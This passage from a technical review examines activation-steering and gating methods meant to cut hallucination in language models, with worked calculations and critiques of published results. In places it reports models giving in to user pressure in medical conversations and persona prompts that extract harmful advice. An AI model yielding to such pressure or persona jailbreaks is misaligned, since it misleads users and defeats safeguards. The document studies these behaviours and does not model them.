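| Qwen1.5-7B | 22.9% | 29.1% | 27.8% |

A fixed strength did better than an adaptive rule in three of the four models. On Mistral, the adaptive rule led by five questions out of 817, but it was picked as the best of nine rules after the scores were known. On 100 open questions, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave truthful answers 94% of the time without steering, 90% with a fixed strength and 83% with either of the two uncertainty rules that Obule tested there.

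The likely reason is that uncertainty did not distinguish wrong answers from right ones. Obule compared tokens from the two and found an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.52, close to chance. This comparison somewhat understates how well uncertainty identifies errors, because it counts every word of a wrong answer as wrong, including words that the right answer shares. But even a perfect measure of uncertainty would work badly on TruthfulQA, because the rule would steer least on confident misconceptions, where the model most needs correcting.

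The entropy rule beat fixed steering in Llama-2-7B-Chat, 46.4% to 45.5%, when the base strength was 0.4 instead of 0.15. Obule suggests that using uncertainty helps once the base strength is high enough. However, the strengths in the last two layers were nearly the same at both settings, so most of the improvement over the weaker setting probably came from the earlier layers, where the strength was fixed.

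### PID steering

Several recent methods borrow terms from control engineering. The *setpoint* is the target value, and the *error* is the setpoint minus the current value. A *gain* is a number or matrix that multiplies the error to give the correction.

Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, treat ordinary steering as *proportional control*, in which the correction is a multiple of the current error. They take the error r(k) at layer k to be the average state for desired examples minus the average for undesired ones. Their method adds two terms, which give it the name PID, for proportional, integral and derivative:

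u(k) = K_p r(k) + K_i [r(0) + … + r(k − 1)] + K_d [r(k) − r(k − 1)]

The proportional gain K_p multiplies the current error, the integral gain K_i multiplies the sum of earlier errors, and the derivative gain K_d multiplies the change in error since the previous layer. For example, if the error along one direction is 4, 3 and 2.5 at the first three layers, and the gains are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2, then the terms at the third layer are 1.25, 0.7 and −0.1, which add up to a push of 1.85.

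The integral term deals with *steady-state error*. If a proportional edit halves the error at each layer but the model's own computation adds 1 back, the error settles at 2, where the edit removes exactly as much as the model adds. An integral term keeps growing while any error remains, so it can eventually cancel the model's constant addition. But the accumulated sum is still there when the error reaches zero, so it pushes the state past the target, which is called *overshoot*. The derivative term reduces overshoot by weakening the push while the error is falling quickly.

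Nguyen and colleagues compute the errors from averages over calibration examples and store one vector per layer, so the method does not react to the question being answered, despite the word "feedback" in the paper's title. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (Skifstad, Yang and Chou, 2026) therefore calls it effectively *open-loop*, meaning it makes corrections without measuring the current state.

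PID steering has worked well against toxic text. It reduced toxic continuations in Llama 3 8B from 5.8% to 0.7%, compared with 1.2% for the best version without the extra terms. Skifstad and colleagues also tested it on TruthfulQA, although truthfulness was not one of its targets. Their scores for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B are identical to two decimal places, including the margins of error, which looks like a copying mistake. The joint score for Qwen-2.5-14B was 53.3%, against 53.2% without steering. So far there is little reason to expect PID steering to reduce hallucination.

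### Linear optimal control

Skifstad and colleagues measure the current state and predict how later layers will change each push. They use the *linear quadratic regulator*, a standard method that chooses the pushes to minimize the sum of the squared deviations from the target, weighted by Q, and the squared sizes of the pushes, weighted by R. The pushes get stronger as Q rises and weaker as R rises. To predict the effect of a push, the method approximates each layer by its *Jacobian* A, a matrix that describes how a small change in the layer's input changes its output.

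With one number and one layer, we can work out the result by hand. Let δ be the deviation from the target. The layer turns it into Aδ and the edit adds u, so the cost is

Q(Aδ + u)² + Ru²

which is lowest at

u = −QAδ / (Q + R)

If Q = R and A = 1, the edit closes half the gap. A state at 2 with a target of 5 has δ = −3, so it gets a push of 1.5 and ends at 3.5, as in the proportional example. If the layer halves the deviation by itself, then A = 0.5 and the push is 0.75.

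In the full method, the push at each layer is

u = (s − v · h)Kv

where v is the truthful direction at length one, s is the setpoint and K is the gain matrix that the cost calculation produces. Skifstad and colleagues compute K once, using Jacobians at the average truthful states. Both K and v are then fixed, so an operator could store Kv as one vector per layer and recompute only the error s − v · h for each token.

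Reusing K assumes that a layer's Jacobian is similar across prompts. In Gemma-2-2B, the Jacobians for unrelated prompts had a similarity of about 0.8, on a scale from 0 to 1, in early and late layers. Similarity was lower in the middle layers, where it was only about 0.5 even for closely related prompts. The predictions are therefore least reliable in the middle layers, where fixed steering often works best.

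The setpoint is measured from zero and equals λ times the distance between the truthful and untruthful averages. If those averages project to 5 and 2, the distance is 3, so λ = 1 sets a target projection of 3, well below the truthful average. Reaching 5 requires a λ of about 1.67. An operator still has to tune λ, along with Q and R.

On TruthfulQA, the method raised Llama-3-8B's joint score from 46.2% to 63.6%. The paper calls this an increase of about 17%, but it is 17.4 percentage points, or 38% in relative terms. Truthfulness rose from 47.4% to 65.8%, while informativeness fell only from 97.4% to 96.7%, so the model did not achieve this by declining to answer.

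To find out how much the prediction contributes, one can compare the method with a PID controller that Skifstad and colleagues built around the same setpoint. Unlike the method of Nguyen and colleagues, this version reads the current state:

| Model | Joint score: unsteered, PID, optimal control | MMLU: unsteered, PID, optimal control |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 48.6%, 58.3%, 67.8% | 51.9%, 50.8%, 48.8% |
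| Llama-3-8B | 46.2%, 63.0%, 63.6% | 64.7%, 64.4%, 65.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 53.2%, 61.5%, 76.3% | 78.8%, 75.9%, 71.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 55.3%, 78.5%, 84.7% | 82.8%, 79.2%, 75.4% |

In Llama-3-8B, the two controllers differ by less than the reported margin of error, so measuring the current state seems to account for nearly the whole gain. In the other models, optimal control raised the joint score further but reduced MMLU accuracy more. Accuracy fell by more than 7 points in both Qwen models, which would exceed even Raj's loosest budget.

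Skifstad and colleagues tuned each method for its target scores and checked MMLU only afterwards. The larger gains may therefore come partly from steering harder. Sweeping λ for both controllers and comparing them at the same drop in MMLU score would separate the benefit of prediction from the effect of stronger steering.

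## Deciding when to intervene

An edit applied to every answer also disturbs answers that were already right. A gate limits this damage by computing a score while the model runs and applying the edit only when the score crosses a threshold τ. The results of Nielsen and colleagues suggest that gating can protect most of the right answers that an always-on method would damage.

### Scores that a gate can monitor

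The distance from a reference, |h − r|, grows with any difference between the current hidden state and the reference, including in topic. A projection, u · h, measures the state along only one direction. Suppose again that the first number in a hidden state measures truthfulness and the second encodes the topic, with r = (3, 0) and u = (1, 0). The states (3, 4) and (−1, 0) are both 4 away from r, but their projections are 3 and −1, so only the projection distinguishes the truthful state from the other. Dividing the projection by the state's length gives the cosine of the angle between h and u, which prevents states from scoring high just for being long.

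Training a probe requires answers labelled right or wrong, whereas next-token entropy needs neither labels nor a reference. *See Only When Needed* (2026) computes entropy inside the network by converting a layer's hidden state into next-token probabilities, and intervenes where the entropy exceeds a fixed threshold. But entropy also rises where several wordings would work equally well, so high entropy doesn't necessarily mean an error is coming.

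The gate can be hard or soft. Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, write both kinds as

h' = h + λ g(h) v

In CAST, g is 1 if the state's alignment with a chosen direction passes a threshold, and 0 otherwise. In DSAS, g is the output of a probe, so the push grows gradually as that output rises. In tests on toxic text, both methods disturbed the model's predictions on ordinary text less than ungated steering did for the same reduction in toxicity. Fereidouni and colleagues then added a gate for each number in the hidden state, so that steering edits a number only if its value is more typical of toxic examples than of harmless ones. Within a fixed limit on the loss of general ability, DSAS alone cut toxic continuations in a small Gemma model from 6.52% to 3.52%, and adding the extra gates cut them to 0.48%. Fereidouni and colleagues did not test the effect on hallucination.

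### Setting the threshold

The simplest rule sets τ at a percentile of the risk scores on answers that the model gets right. At the 90th percentile, for example, the edit fires on about 10% of correct answers. This rule needs no examples of errors, but it doesn't determine how many errors the gate will catch. With labelled right and wrong answers, researchers can also weigh missed triggers, which leave wrong answers unrepaired, against false triggers, which risk damaging correct ones.

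Suppose that a model gives 1,000 answers, 200 of them wrong, and that the edit repairs 30% of the wrong answers it touches and spoils 10% of the right ones. Always on, it repairs 60 and spoils 80, which is worse than doing nothing. A gate that fires on 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones lets the edit touch 160 wrong answers and 80 right ones, so it repairs 48 and spoils 8. The table adds a stricter and a looser threshold for the same score:

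| Gate | Wrong answers edited | Right answers edited | Repaired | Spoiled | Right in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit never on | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 800 |
| Fires on 50% of wrong, 2% of right | 100 | 16 | 30 | about 2 | 828 |
| Fires on 80% of wrong, 10% of right | 160 | 80 | 48 | 8 | 840 |
| Fires on 95% of wrong, 40% of right | 190 | 320 | 57 | 32 | 825 |
| Edit always on | 200 | 800 | 60 | 80 | 780 |

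If a share p of the answers at some score are wrong, editing them increases the number of correct answers when 0.3p is greater than 0.1(1 − p), or when p is above 25%. Loosening the gate from the third row to the fourth adds 30 wrong answers and 240 right ones. Only 11% of these are wrong, so editing them lowers the total number of correct answers. If spoiling a right answer does twice as much harm as repairing a wrong one does good, p must be above 40%.

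These calculations assume that the repair and harm rates stay the same under gating, which could easily be false. The right answers that trigger the gate probably resemble wrong ones and may be unusually easy to spoil. In Li and Li's experiment on tool use, the edit spoiled 56% of the right decisions it acted on. At that rate, the gate in the third row would spoil 45 answers instead of 8 and lose nearly all of its gain. An operator should measure both rates with the gate in place.

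The threshold also depends on how often the model is wrong. If only 50 of the 1,000 answers were wrong, the same gate would repair 12 of them and spoil 9 or 10 correct ones. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) notes that entropy thresholds tuned on equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions need recalibrating for uses with a different mix.

Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *HALMES*, set a limit on false triggers and choose the threshold that catches the most errors within it. Their gate is for models that describe images. A small network uses how the model has distributed its attention over recent tokens to estimate the risk that the next object it names will be absent from the image. The gate switches contrastive decoding on and off rather than a hidden-state edit. Its threshold is higher for switching on than for switching off, so that small fluctuations in the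 estimated risk don't switch it on and off repeatedly.

On a calibration sample, budgets of 5%, 10% and 15% left hallucinations in 31%, 46% and 49% of responses. When Hu and colleagues kept the 5% budget and varied the gap between the two thresholds, gaps of 0, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15 gave rates of 41%, 45%, 31% and 46%. A real effect would be unlikely to make the rate drop so sharply at one gap, so the 31% may be largely due to chance, which weakens the case for a strict budget. On the final test with the same model and decoding method, gated and always-on correction both scored 37.3%.

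A gate may exceed its false-trigger budget once it is running. Hu and colleagues found that their gate was active at about 70% of decoding steps, although the budget was 5% and most captions contained no hallucination. They had set the budget using labelled stretches of text that end just before an object's name, but a caption being generated contains many other positions.

A good control tests whether the gate helps only because it makes the edit act less often. If so, correcting at random steps should work equally well. On 100 images, averaged over five decoding methods, 36.4% of captions named an absent object with correction always on, 36.9% with correction at a random 70% of steps, and 32.4% with the gate, so the choice of steps mattered. However, selective correction is not always better than a simpler change. In the larger test on Qwen3-VL, the five gated methods scored between 29.0%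 and 31.8%, while beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations and needs no correction, scored 30.8%.

### Activation capping

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, introduced a gate in January 2026 that needs no separate switch. They had a model answer questions as itself and in 275 roles, such as a bard or a consultant. Their direction v is the average state for its default answers minus the average for the role-played ones. *Activation capping* then applies

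h' = h + max(τ − v · h, 0) v

where v has length one. Despite the name, the cap is a floor. As in BRACS, a state whose projection is below τ moves up to τ, and any other state stays as it is.

Lu and colleagues set the threshold using the projections of 912,000 recorded answers. They tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and the 25th gave the best balance between reducing harmful responses and preserving ability, so the edit acts only on states below that percentile. They add that the model's average default answer lies at roughly the same point, so many ordinary answers must fall slightly below the threshold and be edited too. This position is surprising, because most of the recorded answers were role-play, which the direction should place lower than default answers. Anyone reproducing the method should check from which end Lu and colleagues count their percentiles.

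Lu and colleagues applied the cap at eight adjacent layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 in Llama 3.3 70B. On 1,100 prompts that used a persona to extract harmful advice, harmful responses fell by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Without steering, these prompts had succeeded at least 65% of the time in every model, so after a 60% cut they would still succeed at least 26% of the time or so. The layers and threshold were also chosen using these same benchmarks, which probably makes the results look better than they are.

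None of this measures factual accuracy. Lu and colleagues tested whether the model stays in its usual character, including in long conversations where it drifts from that character. The knowledge test shows that capping did not make the model forget things, but it does not show that the model fabricates less. The closest link to hallucination is that Qwen sometimes claimed a birthplace and years of work experience when steered away from its default character. But a model can also give a wrong date while staying in character.

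*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, November 2026) followed up by repeating the procedure in 31 languages with Qwen3-32B to test whether an English threshold suits other languages. The average default state was above the English threshold in English but below it in the other 30 languages, and generally furthest below in those with the least text on the web. Steering with an English threshold would therefore edit the model's ordinary answers in those 30 languages.

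Recalibrating the threshold for each language may not be enough, because the direction changes too. The cosine between the English direction and another language's ranged from 0.38 for Swahili to 0.91 for Spanish, compared with 0.97 between two separate English runs. Yoo and colleagues measured where the states lie but did not apply capping in the other languages, so the harm from these false triggers is unknown. Some might help, since pushing toward the assistant end made the model assist with harmful requests less often in the nine languages they tested.

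### Entropy-gated rectification

Capping compares every token with the same threshold. Alvi, Shuvo and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Gated Dynamic Rectification for Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, let the threshold change with the model's uncertainty. Their method is also for models that describe images. The direction v is the average difference between hidden states with the image visible and with it masked, after removing a component associated with guessing from language alone. The risk score is

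R = −cos(h, v)

so risk is high when the state points away from the visual direction. The edit adds a fixed multiple of v whenever R is above τ. Alvi and colleagues set τ at the 80th percentile of risk over states from correct answers, which came to −0.094 in LLaVA-1.5-7B.

The method then lowers the threshold when the previous token's distribution had high entropy. Let e be that entropy, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and w a constant, here 0.5. An obvious formula would be τ(1 − we), which multiplies the threshold by a factor below one. With a positive threshold this works, because 0.094 becomes 0.047 and the edit triggers more easily. But half of −0.094 is −0.047, which is higher than −0.094. The edit would become harder to trigger exactly when the model is most uncertain. Alvi and colleagues use

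τ_eff = τ − we|τ|

which gives −0.094 − 0.047 = −0.141. Take a state whose cosine with v is 0.07, so that its risk is −0.07. It exceeds the original threshold and receives the edit. Under the obvious formula, high entropy would stop that edit, since −0.07 is below −0.047. With the corrected formula the state keeps its edit, and a state with a risk of −0.12 now receives one too.

These are the results for captions by LLaVA-1.5-7B:

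| Gate | Steps edited | Captions with an absent object | Absent objects among all mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0% | 53.0% | 15.3% |
| Fixed threshold | 21.0% | 32.0% | 14.3% |
| Lower fixed threshold | 58.2% | 30.5% | 14.0% |
| Entropy-dependent threshold | 58.0% | 29.0% | 13.6% |

The third row is a control that fires as often as the entropy-dependent gate. The ordinary gated edit accounts for 21 points of the 24-point improvement in the captions, firing more often adds 1.5, and using entropy to choose when to fire adds the last 1.5. Alvi and colleagues give no confidence intervals and acknowledge that they have not established whether this last difference is stable. The comparison also has no row that applies the same vector at every step, so it doesn't show how much gating itself helped.

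Shorter captions explain little of the improvement. The average length fell from 96.1 to 87.6 words, which would account for a fall from 53% to about 50% under the earlier estimate based on length alone. Alvi and colleagues did not report how many of the objects in the images were still mentioned in the captions.

The advantage over the fixed threshold grew with output length, from 0.5 points at 64 tokens to 3 points at 512. The two gates are identical at the first token, because there is no previous distribution to measure, and their accuracy on yes-or-no questions was nearly the same. Alvi and colleagues took the entropy range for the rescaling from short answers, but 71.6% of the steps in captions lie above that range, so in practice the gate mostly switches between two thresholds. Taking the range from ordinary generation instead improved the caption score slightly, to 28.5%, with fewer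 edits.

### RUDDER

Zou, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Residual-Update Steering for Low-Overhead Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision Language Models*, replace the threshold with a soft gate. Their method, RUDDER, computes a new steering vector for each image. While the model reads the image and the prompt, RUDDER records the outputs of one attention layer, averages them over the tokens and scales the result to length one. This vector v needs no calibration examples and no additional run of the model. At each generated token, the method computes s = cos(h, v) and sets the strength to λg, where

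g = A / (A + B), A = log(1 + exp(ks + c)), B = log(1 + exp(−ks + c))

With k = 5 and c = 1, the settings for LLaVA-1.5, g is 0.25 for s = −0.2, 0.5 for s = 0 and 0.75 for s = 0.2, so the push is strongest when the state already agrees with the image. Zou and colleagues describe the opposite, a stronger correction when the model deviates from the visual evidence. If the experiments used the printed formula, RUDDER reinforces grounded states more than it corrects deviating ones.

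The captions did improve in all three models that they tested. The table gives the share of captions with an absent object when the model always takes the most probable token:

| Model | No steering | Fixed strength | Soft gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 48.6% | 42.1% | 39.5% |
| Idefics2 | 46.6% | 30.1% | 28.4% |
| InstructBLIP | 39.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |

Zou and colleagues considered only settings that kept at least 95% of the unsteered model's recall, so the captions did not improve merely by leaving out most objects. The gate gained between 1 and 3 points over a fixed push. Even that gain may not come from good timing, because the fixed version always used the maximum strength λ, while the gated version used a fraction of it. A fixed push at the gated version's average strength would have been a fairer comparison.

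On yes-or-no questions about objects, the soft gate raised LLaVA's accuracy from 85.3% to 86.5%, compared with 85.9% for the fixed push. On InstructBLIP, the two were nearly equal. RUDDER's main advantage may be its speed. It generated output at 96% of the unsteered models' speed, whereas VISTA, a steering method with similar caption scores, ran at 58%.

### COMPASS

Sahay, Pandya and colleagues (2025) introduced COMPASS for text models that answer from a supplied passage. It monitors how much attention each head gives to the passage. A head that gives the passage a share q of its attention gets a score of log(q / (1 − q)), which is 0 when q is a half and −1.39 when q is a fifth. A classifier made of many small decision trees estimates the risk of hallucination from the average, spread and trend of these scores over the last 4, 8 and 16 tokens. Its AUROC was between 0.79 and 0.95, depending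 on the model and dataset.

Sahay and colleagues chose the threshold with the best F1 on development data. F1 balances missed hallucinations against false alarms, but it doesn't measure whether the edit can correct the hallucinations the classifier detects. The threshold with the best F1 therefore may not produce the most correct answers.

When the smoothed risk exceeds the threshold by more than 0.01, a PID controller sets the size of the correction. The derivative gain is zero, so only the proportional and integral terms act. The correction is a number b added to the attention scores of all the passage's tokens in up to 16 heads per layer. This multiplies those tokens' attention weights by exp(b) before the weights are rescaled to add up to one.

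With the printed settings, the intervention is weak and slow. The controller's total output for a layer is at most 1, and the 16 heads share it, so b averages no more than 1/16. At that average, a head that gave the passage 20% of its attention would give it about 21%. Smoothing also delays the response. If the threshold were 0.5 and the estimated risk jumped from 0.2 to 0.9, the smoothed value would cross the threshold only at the third token, and the correction would begin at the fourth. By then the model may already have written the wrong name. The controller's output also starts from a tiny constant and can grow by a factor of only about 1.22 per token. If that constant is one in a million, the value used elsewhere in the paper, the correction needs 58 tokens to reach a tenth of its maximum.

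Sahay and colleagues report that hallucination rates fell by 2.8 to 5.8 percentage points across four models and four datasets, though only one model was tested on all four. Unsupported passages became 11% to 22% less frequent. The results table compares COMPASS only with the unmodified models and omits those models' hallucination rates. It has no figures for a constant correction or for randomly chosen heads, so the gate's contribution is unknown.

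### A gate that reads the user's message

The gates so far monitor the model as it writes. Tripathi, Neupane and colleagues (2026), in *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering*, instead use detectors that read the user's latest message. One detector looks for a false claim and the other for pressure to change an answer. Each gives a value between 0 and 1, which scales its own steering vector:

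h' = h + λ_H g_H v_H + λ_S g_S v_S

The subscript H stands for hallucination and S for sycophancy, meaning giving in to the user. Tripathi and colleagues derived the vectors from pairs of replies to the same question about a patient record, one faithful to the record and one accepting a false claim. They apply the vectors to selected attention heads, as in inference-time intervention, and gradually weaken the steering after the first few tokens.

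The test used 200 patient records and two models, MedGemma-1.5-4B and Gemma-3-12B. After the model answered a question about a record, the user contradicted it four times with growing insistence, finally citing a doctor. Each record was tested with three kinds of challenge, for a total of 600 conversations per model. Unsteered MedGemma gave in at some point in 570 of them. With gated steering, it held out longer in 551 and gave in earlier in 12. Gemma held out longer in 487 and gave in earlier in 48. Holding out longer counts as a success in this test even if the model gives in at the next challenge.

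On held-out messages, the hallucination detector had an AUROC of 0.744 for MedGemma and 0.807 for Gemma, and the pressure detector had 0.942 and 0.841. On normal questions, the gates opened about 4% of the time for hallucination and 2% for sycophancy, and the steered answers meant almost the same as the unsteered ones. Tripathi and colleagues compared gated steering with no steering, but not with applying the same vectors all the time. They also gave the unsteered models only a basic instruction to use the record, so a firmer instruction might have narrowed the gap.

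The detector did trigger falsely when the user was right. In another test, the researchers placed a wrong answer in the conversation and had the user ask the model to check the record again. MedGemma's hallucination gate opened almost fully, with an average value of 0.993, although the user's message contained no false claim. In two of 100 cases, the steered model then rejected information that was in the record. Two cases are few, but the gate value suggests that the detector responds to disagreement in general.

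The experiment measures how well the model resists false claims from the user, which is narrower than measuring hallucination. If a user asks an ordinary question and the model invents a laboratory result, the user's message contains nothing for either detector to find.

### Confident errors

Gates that rely on uncertainty miss the errors a model makes with confidence, as Obule's uncertainty-based strengths do. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) describes a controller that looks up outside information when the entropy of the model's prediction is high. Wrong answers generally had higher entropy than right ones, but common misconceptions had low entropy, so the controller skipped the lookup for them. An entropy-gated edit would skip them too. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) also found that models can hallucinate with high certainty and that existing remedies have limited effect on such cases.

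Simhi and colleagues found that models sometimes give a wrong answer with high certainty even though they have the right one stored. They report rates of 9% to 43% for such errors, in both base models and models trained to follow instructions. Steering may have the best chance of correcting these errors, since it worked much better on known facts than on unknown ones in their experiments. Applying steering only when the model is uncertain could therefore miss many of the errors it can correct and target those it can't.

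Suppose that 60 of the 200 wrong answers in the earlier example are confident errors about known facts, and the other 140 are hesitant errors. If the edit repairs 30 errors in each group, the overall repair rate is still 30%. An entropy gate that fires on all the hesitant errors and none of the confident ones catches 70% of the wrong answers, but it makes only 30 of the 60 possible repairs.

Alvi and colleagues' method is less prone to this problem because entropy only lowers the threshold on a separate risk score. A confident state can still trigger the edit if it points far enough away from the visual direction. A gate that fires when either of two scores is high can catch confident errors that entropy misses, though it will also edit more correct answers. Requiring both to be high would still miss those errors. Simhi and colleagues instead trained a probe specifically on confident errors,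 where it outperformed general-purpose methods by 1% to 5%.

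## Results by kind of task

Results on one kind of task are weak evidence about another, because the right answer has to come from the model's memory, a supplied passage, a chain of reasoning or an image, depending on the task. Many of the figures so far come from TruthfulQA, which mainly tests whether a model repeats misconceptions it learned in training.

### Facts the model lacks

Steering can't supply a fact that the model never stored, so at best it can make the model decline questions that depend on that fact while still answering others that it can answer.

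Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) tested this with CASAL (contrastive activation steering for amortized learning). "Amortized" means that the method does the computation for steering once, during training, instead of at every request. It first sorts questions by asking the model each one ten times. A question counts as known if at least seven answers are right and as unknown if at least seven are wrong. The method discards the rest, which are probably the hardest cases for deciding whether to answer.

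It then records the hidden state at the last token of each question, before the model has written anything, and averages the states for known and unknown questions at one layer. If k is the known average and u the unknown one, the training targets are

h + α(k − u) for known questions

h + α(u − k) for unknown questions

where α is the steering strength. If the averages along some direction are 4 and 2 and α is 0.5, each known state moves up by 1 and each unknown state moves down by 1, so the gap between the averages doubles. In general it grows by a factor of 1 + 2α. Finally, CASAL trains part of that one layer until its outputs come close to the targets, and puts the trained weights back into the model. Nothing has to monitor or edit the hidden states afterwards.

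These are the results for questions from a different part of each dataset than the training questions:

| Measure | TriviaQA, before and after | PopQA, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown questions answered wrongly | 50.7%, 32.4% | 74.4%, 23.4% |
| Known questions declined | 7.9%, 11.7% | 18.2%, 19.1% |
| Accuracy on known questions | 95.8%, 90.1% | 91.1%, 84.3% |

The share of questions declined and the accuracy add up to more than 100%, so the accuracy apparently covers only the questions that the model answered. Multiplying accuracy by the share answered gives right answers as a percentage of all known questions, which fell from 88.2% to 79.5% on TriviaQA and from 74.5% to 68.2% on PopQA. On a test with 500 known and 500 unknown PopQA questions, CASAL would produce about 230 fewer false answers and 32 fewer right ones. Many users would accept that exchange, but the loss of right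 answers doesn't fit the claim that CASAL preserves performance on known questions. In a separate TriviaQA comparison, accuracy and refusals on known questions hardly changed.

Yang and colleagues also trained on TriviaQA and tested on EntityQA, where wrong answers to unknown questions reportedly fell from 50.7% to 11.7%. The hallucination and accuracy figures without steering are identical for EntityQA and TriviaQA's web questions. This looks like a copying mistake, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

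Ordinary training methods reduced hallucination about as much as CASAL did. On the PopQA test above, a model trained on example answers (supervised fine-tuning) answered 24.0% of unknown questions wrongly, compared with 23.4% for CASAL. CASAL's main advantage is that it matched the other methods' results with 640 training examples instead of 12,800. It also reduced hallucination in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images. On questions about pictures of food, wrong answers to unknown questions fell from 72.4% to 33.3%, but the model declined to answer 25.4% of known questions, up from 13.9%.

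A model can decline to answer a question and still fabricate a detail. When asked for the genre of the song "I Wanna Be a Hippy", the trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct usually replied that it had no information. In three of ten printed answers, it also attributed the song to Technotronic, although the artist was Technohead. A measure that counts any expression of ignorance as a refusal would miss this error.

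When steering during generation, the push must depend on the question. Contrastive activation addition reduced hallucination about as much as CASAL, but at layer 30 it cut accuracy on known questions from about 90% to 10%. Layer 30 is an extreme case, because both methods worked best between layers 10 and 20. Still, a constant vector toward declining will push the model to decline known questions too, whereas CASAL's trained layer can respond differently to different hidden states. A gate that reads the hidden state at the end of the question might also vary the push, without changing the weights. Unlike CASAL, it would let an operator switch the edit off for a single request.

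### Supplied passages

When a passage contradicts what a model has stored, it can follow either. Lou, Hu and colleagues looked for a direction that controls this choice in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (2026). They took questions that the model answered correctly from memory but got wrong after reading a false passage, such as one that names Lyon as the capital of France. The steering vector is the average hidden state at the end of the question when the passage is absent, minus the average when it is present. Adding the vector should make the model favour its memory, and subtracting it should make the model favour the passage. They applied the vector at one layer and only at the prompt's last token.

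NQ-Swap again supplies passages with a false answer in place of the true one. These are the results on its test questions:

| Model | True answer from memory, before and after steering toward memory | False answer from the passage, before and after steering toward the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.7%, 56.8% | 49.4%, 55.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.5%, 54.6% | 36.7%, 56.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 32.8%, 80.9% | 52.6%, 65.4% |
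| Mistral-7B | 42.2%, 59.0% | 45.8%, 60.2% |

Vectors from randomly split examples barely changed the scores. Steering toward memory beat all eight competing methods in three of the models and came second in Llama.

Both columns count as successes in the paper, because the aim is to control which source the model uses. For factual accuracy, the second column shows steering making the model worse. Suppose that the passage and the model's memory disagree, the passage is right in a share a of cases, and memory is right in a share m. If the model follows the passage with probability c, its accuracy is

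ca + (1 − c)m

Raising c improves accuracy only when a is greater than m. With a = 0.6 and m = 0.3, raising c from 0.5 to 0.7 lifts accuracy from 45% to 51%. With a = 0.2 and m = 0.7, the same increase lowers accuracy from 45% to 35%. In NQ-Swap, a is zero by design, so following the passage more often can only increase factual error.

Lou and colleagues also tested steering on RGB, a test of answering from retrieved documents. They used 100 questions whose passages all support a planted false answer, and the scoring gives credit for that answer. Llama's score rose from 62% to 82%, so it gave 20 more false answers, and the other three models gave between 5 and 17 more. This is an improvement only in faithfulness to the passages. In discussing individual answers, Lou and colleagues attribute these gains to positive strengths, but they define positive strengths as favouring memory, so anyone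 reusing the vector should check its sign.

Gains were much smaller with more realistic retrieval. On 500 questions from CRAG, whose passages can be outdated or only partly relevant, scores rose by 1.1 to 2.5 points. The clearest practical benefit was on LoCoMo-Plus, whose 401 items depend on something said earlier in a long conversation, so the model can't answer from its stored facts alone. Qwen's score rose from 28.2% to 45.4% and Gemma's from 9.2% to 17.2%, while Llama and Mistral gained 3 to 4 points.

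Steering toward memory reduced accuracy even when the prompt contained no passage, to between 80.8% and 98.0% on four sets of questions that the unsteered model always answered correctly. An operator would therefore want to steer only when a check detects a conflict between the passage and the model's memory, and would still need some way to determine which of the two is right.

The gains in Llama also look weaker if one counts missing outputs. When Lou and colleagues applied the NQ-Swap vector to other datasets, the number of valid outputs fell at the strengths they selected:

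| Dataset | Answers from memory among valid outputs, unsteered | Answers from memory among valid outputs, steered |
|---|---|---|
| ParaConflict | 15.9% of 1,711 | 85.6% of 1,687 |
| MacNoise | 46.7% of 1,047 | 72.4% of 749 |
| MemoTrap | 67.0% of 624 | 85.6% of 465 |
| CounterFact | 36.1% of 2,160 | 48.1% of 1,565 |

On MacNoise, the number of answers from memory rose only from about 489 to 542. On MemoTrap it fell from about 418 to 398, and on CounterFact from about 780 to 753. If the missing outputs count as failures, steering helped substantially only on ParaConflict.

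Lou and colleagues suggest that different tasks share one direction for using information in the prompt. Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, found much less transfer. They swapped the values along a learned direction between prompts that presented the context as more or less authoritative. Swapping along a direction learned on the same task closed 57% of the gap in how often the model chose each source, while using one learned on another task closed 9%. The two results don't strictly conflict, because Lou and colleagues added a large vector rather than swapping values that occur naturally. But a vector can shift answers on many tasks without being what the unedited model uses to choose between sources.

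Editing individual attention heads may transfer even less well. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) cites earlier work in which heads that favoured the context and heads that favoured memory switched roles when the conflict between the two changed slightly.

### Multi-step reasoning

In a chain of reasoning, the hidden state that would help at one step may be wrong for the next. A fixed average of truthful states can't adjust for this, and fixed vectors brought no significant improvement on the medical exam questions described earlier. Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026) therefore recompute the steering direction at every token in *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering*. Their method, USteer, finds the direction without labelled answers.

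USteer takes the hidden state at one of the upper layers and applies the model's final normalisation, as if the network ended there. Call the result z. Each possible next token has a vector of output weights, and the token whose vector has the highest product with z is the current favourite. With w as the favourite's vector, the confidence score is

g = (w · z)² / |z|²

The score rises as the direction of z gets closer to that of w. USteer then moves the hidden state a fixed distance in the direction that raises g fastest. The reference is therefore the output vector of the token the model already ranks highest.

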